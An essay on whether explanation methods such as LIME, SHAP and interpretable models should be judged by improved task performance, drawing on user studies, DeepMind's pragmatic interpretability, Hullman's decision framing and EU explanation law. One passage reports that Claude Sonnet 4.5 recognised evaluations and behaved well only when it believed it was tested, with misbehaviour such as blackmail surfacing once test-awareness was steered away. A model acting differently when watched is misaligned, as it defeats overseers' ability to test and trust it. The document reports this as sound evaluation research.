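# Should an explanation method be judged by whether it improves task performance?

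## What counts as an improvement in performance?

A predictive model is a computer program that takes a description of a case and returns an output, such as a category or a probability. The items in the description are called features. For a hospital patient, they might be age, blood oxygen and past illnesses. Developers make the model by running a training algorithm on many past cases whose outcomes they know. They then usually test it on held-out data, which are past cases they didn't use for training, and count how often it gets those right.

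A good score on held-out data is a reason to expect good results on further cases of the same kind, but it doesn't show how the model gets them. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an article on what people want from interpretable models, describes a hypothetical image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier might label every orange object a basketball and still score well on held-out pictures, because basketballs are the only orange objects in those pictures too.

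An explanation method produces an account of why a model gives its outputs. Researchers disagree about whether such a method has to improve someone's results to be worth having. Part of the disagreement is about whose results should improve, and on which tasks.

### The main kinds of explanation method

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as why the model gave a particular patient a 24% risk of dying. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggest in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that a scientist or someone checking for bias may need a global explanation, while someone justifying a particular loan refusal needs a local one.

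LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, is a local method, meaning that it explains one output at a time. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case by deleting parts at random (words from a text, patches from an image), runs the model on every copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the model under study, π weights each copy by its closeness to the original, L measures how badly g imitates f on the weighted copies, and Ω penalises complexity. g may use only a handful of words or patches, often ten. LIME picks them with the lasso, or L1 regularisation, a way of fitting a linear model that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. The user sees a short list of words or symptoms with weights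 for and against the output. Because the copies are a random sample, the list carries some sampling uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is also a feature attribution method, meaning that it gives each feature a score for its contribution to an output. It starts from the model's average output and reveals the patient's features one at a time, noting how far each moves the expected output. Say the average risk is 10% and one patient scores 24% because of age and blood oxygen. With age revealed first, the expected risk goes from 10% to 16%, and oxygen takes it to 24%. With oxygen first it goes to 20%, and age adds only 4 points. SHAP averages over all the orders, so age gets 5 points and oxygen 9, and the scores add up to the 14 points that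 needed explaining. In general the score of feature i among M features is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where S runs over every set of the other features and f(S) is the expected output for someone who knows only the features in S. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only additive scoring that satisfies three conditions they consider desirable, one of which is that the scores sum to the output. Twenty features already make over a million sets, so working versions approximate, often by assuming that the features are independent of one another. In a hospital, where age and illness go together, that assumption is false.

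Example-based methods explain a model's output by showing other cases. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses the two cases most similar to the one being explained, one that the model gives the same label and one that it gives a different label. A radiologist might learn that the model labels a tumour malignant because it resembles certain earlier tumours, and can then look at those tumours.

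Other tools examine a neural network's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes on the way to the output. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another and checks whether the output changes. A sparse autoencoder represents activations as a few active features from a large set. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which patching may reveal that a clinical model relies on patients' demographic details. Most of these tools need the network's weights, which companies often don't release.

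### Faithfulness

An explanation can be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does) from plausibility (how convincing people find it). A text generator trained on human-written justifications will produce plausible explanations, but they may not be faithful.

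Researchers can't directly observe a model's reasoning and compare an explanation with it, so they use proxies for faithfulness. They may erase the features that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Ribeiro and colleagues instead tested LIME on simple models whose important features were already known, at most ten per case, and LIME recovered over 90% of them. This is a good result, but LIME is least needed for models this simple. The proxies rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results across tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

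Faithfulness does not count as performance here, because an explanation can describe a model perfectly without changing anyone's results.

### Three things that can get better

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes a model, by Caruana and colleagues, that estimated pneumonia patients' risk of death. It assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because they had received more aggressive treatment. The example below is based on this model, but its other details are invented.

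"Better performance" can mean that **the model's own predictions improve** when someone feeds the explanation back into it or its training. Developers can do this with influence functions, which estimate how much each training case affected the model. Orgad and colleagues cite Koh and Liang, who used influence functions to find mislabelled cases and raise accuracy. Our hospital's developers might find a few hundred wrongly coded deaths the same way, drop them and retrain.

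An improvement can also mean that **a person or another system makes better decisions** with the explanation. Guo and colleagues give the example of a physician who must decide whether to order a biopsy, using a chest X-ray, a risk score and an explanation of the score. The model stays the same, and the improvement is measured by how many patients get the right procedure.

Improved performance can also mean that **someone does better at a task about the model**: finding a fault in it, choosing between two models, or predicting what it will output. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe a prediction test called forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and must state the model's output, whether or not that output is correct.

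The asthma fault shows how one method can pass one of these tests and fail two others. Suppose SHAP consistently gives asthma a negative score. A reviewer who knows some medicine sees that using the model to decide who needs a bed would be dangerous, so SHAP passes as a tool for finding faults. The developers then delete the asthma feature and retrain, and accuracy on the hospital's held-out records falls slightly, because asthma was associated with survival in those records. On the ward, a doctor who already admits every asthmatic patient makes the same decisions with or without the SHAP chart.

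Other combinations are also easy to construct. Dropping the miscoded deaths improves the model's predictions, although the doctors never see an influence score and don't understand the model any better. Jacovi and Goldberg describe another fictional case, in which a heat map highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the maps that look sensible, distrust the ones that don't, and make better decisions as a result. But the maps would mislead anyone who used them to find out which words the model relies on.

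Whether the model's predictions "improved" also depends on the data one checks. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and a second version on text from which they had removed many features that would not generalise, such as tell-tale header words. On held-out posts from the same newsgroups the cleaning looked like a mistake:

| Classifier | Held-out newsgroup posts | Web pages from elsewhere |
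|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

With LIME's explanations, most crowd workers with no training in machine learning could pick out the version that did better on the web pages. In another experiment, workers marked words for deletion from the original classifier. After three rounds, which took about eleven minutes of work along each chain of workers, the retrained classifiers also did much better on the web pages. So in the same paper, LIME helped people with a task about a model and helped improve a model's predictions. The asthma deletion might look equally good if the hospital could test it on patients whom doctors had treated without regard to asthma, but the hospital has no records of such patients.

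In the paper's best-known experiment, also about fault-finding, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed its outputs to 27 graduate students. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue; afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment compared the students only with their own earlier answers, so some of the change may come from having a second look. The fault was also planted and easy to see in a picture. The result is decent evidence that LIME can expose such a fault, but little evidence that it can expose subtler ones.

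### How strong is the claim?

Under the performance criterion, an explanation method should be judged by whether it improves results on a stated task compared with a baseline. The baseline is the result without the explanation, or with the best simpler method. The choice of baseline matters. Orgad and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers compare their methods only with other interpretability methods, when prompting or fine-tuning might be enough.

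People can accept the criterion in stronger or weaker forms. They may think a performance gain is *necessary* for usefulness, so that a method which improves nothing is useless. They may think it is *sufficient*, so that any method which produces a gain is useful. Or they may treat it as *evidence*, to weigh with other evidence.

These three views differ when a study finds no improvement. Suppose the hospital runs a careful trial and doctors with SHAP charts decide no better than doctors without them. If an explanation method must improve decisions to be useful, SHAP is useless for that purpose in that hospital. If better decisions are sufficient but not necessary, the trial doesn't settle whether SHAP is useful. If better decisions are one kind of evidence, the trial is evidence against SHAP, though the asthma fault that SHAP exposed still counts in its favor.

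Guo and colleagues hold that explanations are valuable "insofar as they improve an agent's expected decision performance", which makes a gain both necessary and sufficient for value. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that researchers commonly assume sufficiency, reasoning that a system useful in an application must be somehow interpretable. They themselves make the weaker claim that success on the real end task is "strong evidence of success". Orgad and colleagues want practical gains to be a core criterion but do not require them of every piece of research. They add that a demonstrated application is evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour rather than an artefact of the analysis.

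Whether a gain supports an explanation depends on how the gain comes about, so that last point can hold even though it seems to conflict with the punctuation heat map, where the gain was real and the explanation was nonsense. If an explanation identifies a component as the source of a behaviour, and altering that component changes this behaviour and little else, the success depends on how the model works and supports the explanation. A gain that depends on a user's impression of the explanation may reflect only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg grant that their imaginary system is useful, so a gain can still be sufficient for usefulness on that task. Their example shows that a gain doesn't establish faithfulness, which matters to, say, a judge who takes a risk score's explanation as a true account of how the score was produced.

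### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

LIME and SHAP are post-hoc methods, which explain a model that already exists. The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that people can read it directly, such as a short list of rules or a linear model with few features. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* for using interpretable models wherever the stakes are high.

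Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the model itself, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with it 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but misdescribe what it computes. For example, a rule that uses race may closely imitate a model that uses age and criminal history, because the three are correlated. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that complete faithfulness is generally unattainable and aim only for faithfulness near the case being explained. Jacovi and Goldberg would grade faithfulness by degree. The limit Rudin identifies is real, but how much it matters depends on the user's task.

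For the performance criterion, the bigger difference between post-hoc explanations and interpretable-by-design models is the baseline. Adding a post-hoc explanation doesn't change the model's predictions until someone acts on it, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it. An interpretable-by-design model can't be separated from its constraints, which shape its predictions, so the natural comparison is with a different, less constrained model. The question about predictions then usually becomes whether interpretability reduces accuracy, and equal accuracy counts as a good result.

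Rudin thinks simple models often predict as accurately as complex ones when the data are structured and the features meaningful. She reports that a rule list using only age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that uses more than 130 factors. She also describes a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, but it improved significantly when people could interpret the results and reprocess the data. Rudin is describing her own project and gives no figure for the later gain, but it is an example of a readable model helping people improve predictions.

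A model that is called interpretable may not be. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of attention weights, which some researchers took to be a built-in explanation of language models until later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. A rule list can also grow too long for anyone to follow. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that people should evaluate an explanation the same way regardless of its origin. That seems right for decisions and for tasks about the model, because the hospital can give some doctors the rule list and others only its output, just as it can give or withhold a SHAP chart.

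## Why judge an explanation by what it improves?

In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers mostly identified interpretable models on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". Researchers often claimed that a class of models, such as rule lists, was interpretable, and then presented an algorithm for finding good models in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept that such intuitions are a reasonable first test, because the explanations are meant for humans. But we can't settle by intuition whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples.

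People who favour judging explanations by task performance share this complaint. They add that convincing explanations have misled users, and that an explanation is only a means to another goal.

### Methods that can't fail

A method will rarely look bad if its inventors also choose the properties it should have and the examples that illustrate it. Orgad and colleagues note that interpretability researchers can publish on novelty alone, whereas most other machine learning researchers have to show gains on an established benchmark. They also cite Stephen Casper, who argued in 2023 that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools.

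Researchers can improve a number without knowing what the improvement means. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, a Google DeepMind team describes its work on sparse autoencoders. The team spent months reducing approximation error, which is roughly how much a network's predictions worsen when the autoencoder's version of its activations replaces the original. Zero error would have been wonderful, but the researchers didn't know what a somewhat lower error meant or how low it had to go. They say they learned far more by trying the autoencoders on particular tasks, and the mixed results led them to give sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

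This is a good argument for tests that a method can fail, but such tests needn't measure performance. Suppose a researcher claims to have found the component that a language model uses to compare items when it sorts a list. Orgad and colleagues point out that altering this component should make two chosen items swap places without changing unrelated behaviour. If the items don't swap, that is evidence against the claim, and the test doesn't require any improvement in the model's sorting.

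The DeepMind team accepts predictions of this kind as tasks, as long as researchers don't state the result purely in interpretability's own vocabulary. On this view, finding a feature inside a model that looks as if it represents "I am being tested" is weak evidence. Researchers have better evidence if adding a vector made from test-related prompts to the model's activations changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

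### Explanations that convince without helping

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an experiment on matching submitted papers to reviewers. Participants did a simplified version of the task, matching a summary to one of several articles. Most of those who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights helped, yet they made worse decisions. In one example, SHAP did not clearly highlight the phrase about rising river levels that distinguished the right article from the others.

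Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues found a similar mismatch among professionals in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. Three fraud analysts reviewed real past purchases from an online merchant, 500 in each condition. In one condition they saw the purchase details and a model's fraud score. In others they also saw the six features that LIME, TreeInterpreter, or a version of SHAP ranked highest. Two more conditions used fake explanations, with features picked at random or irrelevant details such as the seconds in the timestamp.

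With the real explanations, the share of decisions the analysts said they were sure about rose by more than ten percentage points. Their decisions were no better, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter each added about 15 seconds per purchase. With the fake explanations, the analysts felt less confident but did about as well. They saw the conditions in a fixed order, so growing familiarity could have raised their confidence. But familiarity can't fully explain the changes, because the fake explanations came last and confidence fell again.

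So users' ratings are a poor substitute for measuring results. The harder question is which cheap tests, if any, can stand in for expensive ones. Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted the options into three levels:

- **Application-grounded** tests use real users and the real task, or part of it, such as doctors diagnosing patients. The authors suggest comparing the method with explanations that humans write.
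- **Human-grounded** tests use simpler tasks that lay people can do. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change in the input to get a different output.
- **Functionally-grounded** tests use no people, only a formal measure such as how few features a model uses.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted formal measures, the cheapest level of evaluation, once experiments with people had validated them. They thought such measures may also be appropriate when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could use it to learn which properties make a method useful for which tasks, and then test for these properties more cheaply. Doshi-Velez and Kim admitted that filling in the table would be expensive, since every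 cell needs an experiment in a real application.

Chen and Talwalkar's group has tried screening explanation methods with simulated users, which is cheaper than a user study. They train a machine learning model on what a user would see (the purchase, the score and the explanation) and check how well it predicts whether the purchase was fraudulent. If the explanation doesn't improve the model's predictions, a user study may not be worth running. In the fraud setting, the explanations helped neither the simulated users nor the real analysts. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the screening method, because a test that rejected every explanation would have given the same result.

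### Explanation as a means

Summarising her paper with Guo and Ustun in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman argues that anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a task, or a class of tasks, on which it improves performance. They should also supply a model of expected use, an account of how the user gets from the explanation to the better result. One of her examples is a person refused a loan who must decide whether to put effort into changing the application. An explanation that their age lowered the score may be faithful, but they can't act on it.

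Once someone has named the end, explanations have to compete with other ways of reaching it. Chen and Talwalkar set out a three-step workflow for this:

1. Define a concrete use case, if necessary with experts in the field.
2. Select the methods to test, including baselines that are not explanations.
3. Compare them, starting with cheap tests to narrow the field and finishing with real users.

The second step mattered in the paper-matching experiment. The best tool, which the researchers designed for the task, highlighted similar passages in the two documents but didn't explain why the model gave its scores. If the researchers had compared explanation methods only with each other, the one they chose as best would have been worse than no explanation at all.

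A missing baseline can also make an explanation look better than it is. Amarasinghe and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which five anaesthetists assessed patients' risk of low blood oxygen during surgery. They did better with a model's prediction and a SHAP explanation than with their own knowledge alone. But the experiment didn't test the prediction without the explanation, so the prediction alone may account for the improvement.

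The means-end argument is weakest where it assumes that if explanations serve an end, we can score that end. Doshi-Velez and Kim think people need explanations precisely when they can't write down everything they want from a system, as often happens with safety and fairness. In those cases, any task people specify will leave out something they want.

Readers commenting on Hullman's post gave two reasons for providing explanations, and the performance criterion can handle only the first. One reader pointed out that a radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to rely on a black box, so an explanation could help by getting an accurate tool into use. The criterion accounts for this benefit if the hospital counts results for all patients, including those whose doctors would otherwise ignore the tool. Another reader suggested that people may be owed explanations out of respect,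 even when the explanations make decisions worse by the chosen measure. Hullman agrees that a full account should cover cases where the stated task may be the wrong one. She adds that most vague research on explanations doesn't explore such cases, and that the researchers struggle to state a goal even where a clear one is available.

### The "pragmatic" and "actionable" proposals

The DeepMind team used to aim to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. It now asks researchers to start from a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal towards making artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) go well. Since nobody can experiment on future systems, researchers should then find a "proxy task", an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make you believe you had got closer to the North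 Star.

Projects can also start from curiosity. For these, the team recommends setting a time limit, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that validates the findings. Researchers who can't find one should move on, or extend the time limit once at most. In any project, they should try simple methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, and develop new methods only when those fail. The team thinks researchers should also judge ambitious reverse-engineering "via empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

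Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's proposal, gives separate reasons for the task and the North Star. Researchers can easily fool themselves, so an objective task helps them check whether an insight is true. But a true insight can be useless, so the task also has to connect to something that matters. The argument about methods that can't fail supports only the need for an objective task. The need for a North Star depends on what the research is for, and someone who wants to understand neural networks for their own sake could reasonably reject it.

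The team's favourite example is Anthropic's audit of its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved 0% of the time on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Anthropic's researchers took the difference in the model's activations between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%, which counted as success because the test had started to measure the right thing again. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that the subtraction might itself have induced some misbehaviour. The team doubts this but thinks researchers must check.

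Orgad and colleagues (2026) define their standard more broadly. They call interpretability work actionable if its insights guide people towards a goal outside interpretability, through decisions they would not otherwise have made. They grade work on how concretely it specifies those decisions and how well their benefit has been validated. A method for editing facts in a model, with evidence that the edits work, scores high on both criteria, while a paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" scores low.

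Their checklist asks researchers to:

- choose a specific problem and an audience;
- propose an action and, where possible, try it themselves;
- test it on large models and realistic data;
- check that it beats standard methods, generalises, and doesn't damage other abilities.

Making interpretability research actionable seems to be hard even for researchers who want to do it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

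Like Orgad and colleagues, the DeepMind team allows for work that doesn't yet meet its standard. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven science the field needs, but they think some researchers should do it.

### Few of them ask for more accurate models

These researchers all want explanations to improve performance, but they want different things to improve. Chen and Talwalkar want users to make better decisions in a real application. Hullman wants a higher score on a stated decision, which could be a doctor's, a loan applicant's or a developer's. The DeepMind team will accept successfully predicting how a model behaves, or discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into it. Orgad and colleagues include regulators, who might find a method useful if it makes a safety audit cheaper than blunt measures like pausing deployment.

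None of them requires the model's own predictions to get more accurate. Doshi-Velez and Kim list improved prediction among their functionally-grounded tests, but only for a kind of model that experiments with people have already shown to be interpretable. In their view, higher accuracy alone doesn't show whether anyone understands the model.

The demand that interpretability research produce better models comes mainly from outside the field. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to the complaint that interpretability has produced no major innovations in AI. It gives examples of improved models, including a 2013 image classifier that set a new record after its designers used a new attribution method to study an earlier network. Orgad and colleagues concede that practitioners who mainly want better models need decisive evidence that interpretability beats the alternatives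 with little extra effort, and that many lines of research lack such evidence. They also mention that some safety researchers regard performance improvements as a "dual use" problem, since the same insight can make a dangerous system more capable.

### Badly specified tasks

A performance test is only as informative as its task. The fraud experiment described above was a revised version of one that Jesus and colleagues had run in 2021, with the same merchant and the same three analysts:

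| | 2021 experiment | Revised experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud among the purchases | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Main measure | Accuracy and related counts | Share of possible revenue lost |
| Purchases per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Did explanations improve decisions? | Yes | No evidence that they did |

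The change of measure matters because mistakes don't all cost the same. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted approving a fraudulent $100 purchase as a $300 loss and blocking a legitimate one as an $80 loss. When the analysts got the model's score as well as the raw data, their accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2%, but nearly all the improvement came from blocking fewer legitimate purchases. They caught about the same share of fraud as before, and the revenue lost fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

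However, the measure can't fully explain why the two experiments disagree about explanations, because in the revised version explanations made no significant difference to accuracy either. The disagreement may be due to the more realistic mix of purchases, the option to escalate, or luck in one of the experiments. Nobody can tell which, because the researchers changed several things at once.

In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman's main objection to both recent proposals is this kind of ambiguity. She agrees that researchers should use concrete tasks, but thinks neither proposal defines "concrete task" precisely enough. Suppose auditors use a sparse autoencoder to decide whether a model's training data included toxic comments, and do no better than without it. The autoencoder may be useless, the task may have been too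 easy or too hard, or the auditors may have been pursuing a different goal from the one the researchers scored.

Her answer is to state the task as a decision problem. Researchers specify what might be true (toxic data or not), what the auditor can do (flag the model or not), what the auditor sees, and how each action scores in each case. They tell participants the scoring and how common toxic data is. Before running the study, they work out how much better an ideal decision-maker would do with the information about each model than without it. If 99 models in 100 are clean and the score is accuracy, an auditor who never flags a model gets 99%. No explanation could then add more than one percentage point, so the researchers should pick another task.

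Hullman would also ask auditors to estimate the probability that the data was toxic. If their estimates are accurate but their decisions are bad, they got the information and failed to use it. If their estimates are inaccurate too, the explanation may not have conveyed the information.

The revised fraud experiment doesn't fully meet Hullman's standard. Amarasinghe and colleagues set the exact costs partly by consulting the analysts afterwards, so the analysts can't have known the precise scoring rule while they worked. This probably matters little, since the analysts are professionals who know what the merchant cares about, and the findings held when the researchers varied the costs.

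Hullman's method makes a result easier to interpret, but doesn't guarantee that the task was worth studying. She accepts that there are many ways to set up a decision problem and that someone has to choose one. A trial of SHAP charts on a hospital ward wouldn't test whether the charts expose faults like the asthma one, no matter how precisely the hospital specified the trial.

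## What can explanations do that a performance score misses?

The asthma fault comes from a real project and is probably the best-known reason to think an explanation can be worth having when no score improves. Other reasons are that institutions owe people an account of their decisions, that someone has to answer for mistakes, and that understanding is worth having for its own sake. Defenders of the performance criterion can reply to each of these that the benefit would show up in the score if the task were better chosen. This reply is more convincing for some of the reasons than for others, and if it always works, the criterion may no longer rule anything out.

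### A fault that accuracy didn't reveal

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

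The researchers were also training a less accurate model made of readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later retelling, reports that the researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Because asthma makes pneumonia so dangerous, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

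The rule correctly predicted that asthmatic patients were at low risk under normal care. But using it to send them home could have killed them, because their low risk depended on the treatment they would then miss. Testing the rule on held-out records couldn't reveal this problem, because those patients had received the same treatment.

The researchers didn't see the rule that asthma lowers risk inside the neural networks, but they inferred that the networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to repair it, such as removing the asthma feature, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same rule about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by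 changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more flexible readable model on data from the same project, covering 14,199 patients. The model adds up the contributions of individual features, which doctors can view as curves, and of ten pairs of features, which they can view as heat maps. It showed the asthma pattern again, along with two that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk. The researchers suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care, but recommend investigating before anyone edits the model. This time the readable model also predicted slightly better, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846 and 0.849 for two less readable methods.

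The asthma case is strong evidence that held-out accuracy can miss a deadly fault, but weaker evidence for explanation methods in general. People found the fault in a readable model, not in a post-hoc explanation of the network, and they questioned it because it contradicted what they knew about asthma. They might have overlooked an equally dangerous pattern that looked plausible. It's also hard to know whether choosing logistic regression helped patients overall, because a less accurate model makes more ordinary mistakes.

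A defender of the criterion can say that the project scored the wrong task. Caruana (2022) similarly argues in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The right score for a hospital would be how many patients survive when doctors follow the model's advice. An explanation that led someone to remove the asthma pattern would greatly improve that score.

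But the hospital can't safely measure that score. Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better data. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, argues in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that "judicious testing should be enough". He says doctors don't fully know how most of the 4,900 drugs they routinely prescribe work, but trust them because of randomised trials. However, the pneumonia researchers were deciding which model was safe enough to put into a trial, so they needed some check beforehand, just as drug developers test a compound in the laboratory before giving it to patients.

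Fault-finding is a safer task to score. Researchers could plant faults like the asthma one in a model, give some reviewers explanations and others only the model, and count the faults each group finds. Reviewers with only the model could run it on the same patient with and without asthma, then do the same for the other 45 features in the pneumonia data. If they find as many faults as reviewers with SHAP charts, the charts add nothing and SHAP fails the test. Faults that involve two features at once would be harder for them to find, since 46 features make 1,035 pairs, so explanations may help there.

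Whether an explanation method improves task performance is still a meaningful test when the task is finding faults. But the experiment can only measure how well people find the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. The researchers in the 1990s rejected the neural networks because of faults that nobody had anticipated.

### Reasons for the person affected

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet failed to give the customer the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that EU data protection law requires. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), by the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the court's ruling on what the company had to provide (case C-203/22).

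The Court ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their personal data it used and how. It suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company says the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

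Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, creates a similar right for decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

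It's less clear when people can start using this right. The Act's article on dates, the European Union's *Entry into Force and Application*, sets a general date of 2 August 2026 and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law from July, changed the dates for high-risk systems. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that the obligations for standalone high-risk systems now apply only from 2 December 2027. The rules that classify these systems as high-risk apply from the same date. So Article 86 seems to apply already, but it may have little practical effect until December 2027.

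We can measure part of these rights as task performance. The Court wants the explanation to help people "understand and challenge" the decision. Researchers could take past credit refusals, some based on wrong data, and test whether applicants who see an explanation can better tell which ones to challenge. Most people who received only the algorithm would probably do badly, so this test would support the Court's view that the algorithm is not enough.

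The test doesn't measure two parts of the right. First, the Court requires the company to give the principles it actually applied, so the explanation must be faithful. A made-up explanation might pass the test by prompting applicants to check their records, but it would still break the rule. Second, a customer whom the company was correct to refuse has the same claim to reasons as one who would win an appeal. If a trial found that explanations never changed an outcome, that would be a reason to improve them, but it wouldn't show that the company owed customers no explanation.

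Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, doubt that the popular methods can give people what such laws promise. LIME explains the output of a simpler imitation of the model, so its reasons may not be the ones behind the actual decision. Those reasons also depend on how the developer chooses to measure closeness between cases and how heavily to penalise complexity. Mathematics doesn't settle either choice, so two careful developers could give an applicant different reasons for the same refusal. Babic and Cohen conclude that these explanations often can't guide people's plans, reveal the real reasons for a decision, or help anyone decide whether to blame someone for it. They would rather use interpretable models where appropriate and admit that this sometimes reduces accuracy.

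This criticism applies to LIME more than to the kind of explanation that the Court suggested. The company can find out whether a higher income would have changed the result by changing the income and running the real model again. The answer will be true of that model, but it may be incomplete, since several other changes might have worked too and the company chooses which to mention.

Babic and Cohen's first complaint is about performance. An explanation has failed at a task if a loan applicant follows it by paying off a credit card and is refused again. Their second complaint, that the reasons given aren't the real ones, would still apply even if the applicant got the loan.

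### Are reliable systems enough?

Krishnan (2020) denies that people need explanations for these purposes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, summarises her as arguing that a decision-maker is justified in relying on a system if it is reliable enough, even if nobody can explain its outputs. She also argues that auditors can find discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, and that developers can then correct the bias with standard techniques. When a person and a system disagree, she thinks the person only needs to know which features the system used.

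Krishnan seems largely right about discrimination. Rudin pointed out that an imitation of a model may use race when the model doesn't, so a post-hoc explanation can be worse evidence of discrimination than a simple count of who gets loans. Krishnan's argument is less convincing for individual complaints. Buijsman notes that a system can be acceptable overall and still get one person's case wrong. An applicant may accept every fact in the file and object to how the lender weighed them, and statistics about other applicants don't help with that objection.

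Buijsman also draws on philosophers who think people need reasons even when the outcomes are good. If they are right, perfect accuracy wouldn't remove that need. Vredenburgh argues for a right to "informed self-advocacy", which includes being able to use a system of rules to pursue your own goals and to hold others to account for mistakes. Lazar argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that the people with this power must justify it even if they use it for the common good.

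Buijsman doesn't think outcomes favour the sceptics either. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate. A more accurate system can therefore lead to worse decisions, though it doesn't follow that explanations would have helped. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods bring little or no improvement in most studies, but he suspects this is because they don't give people any real understanding of the system.

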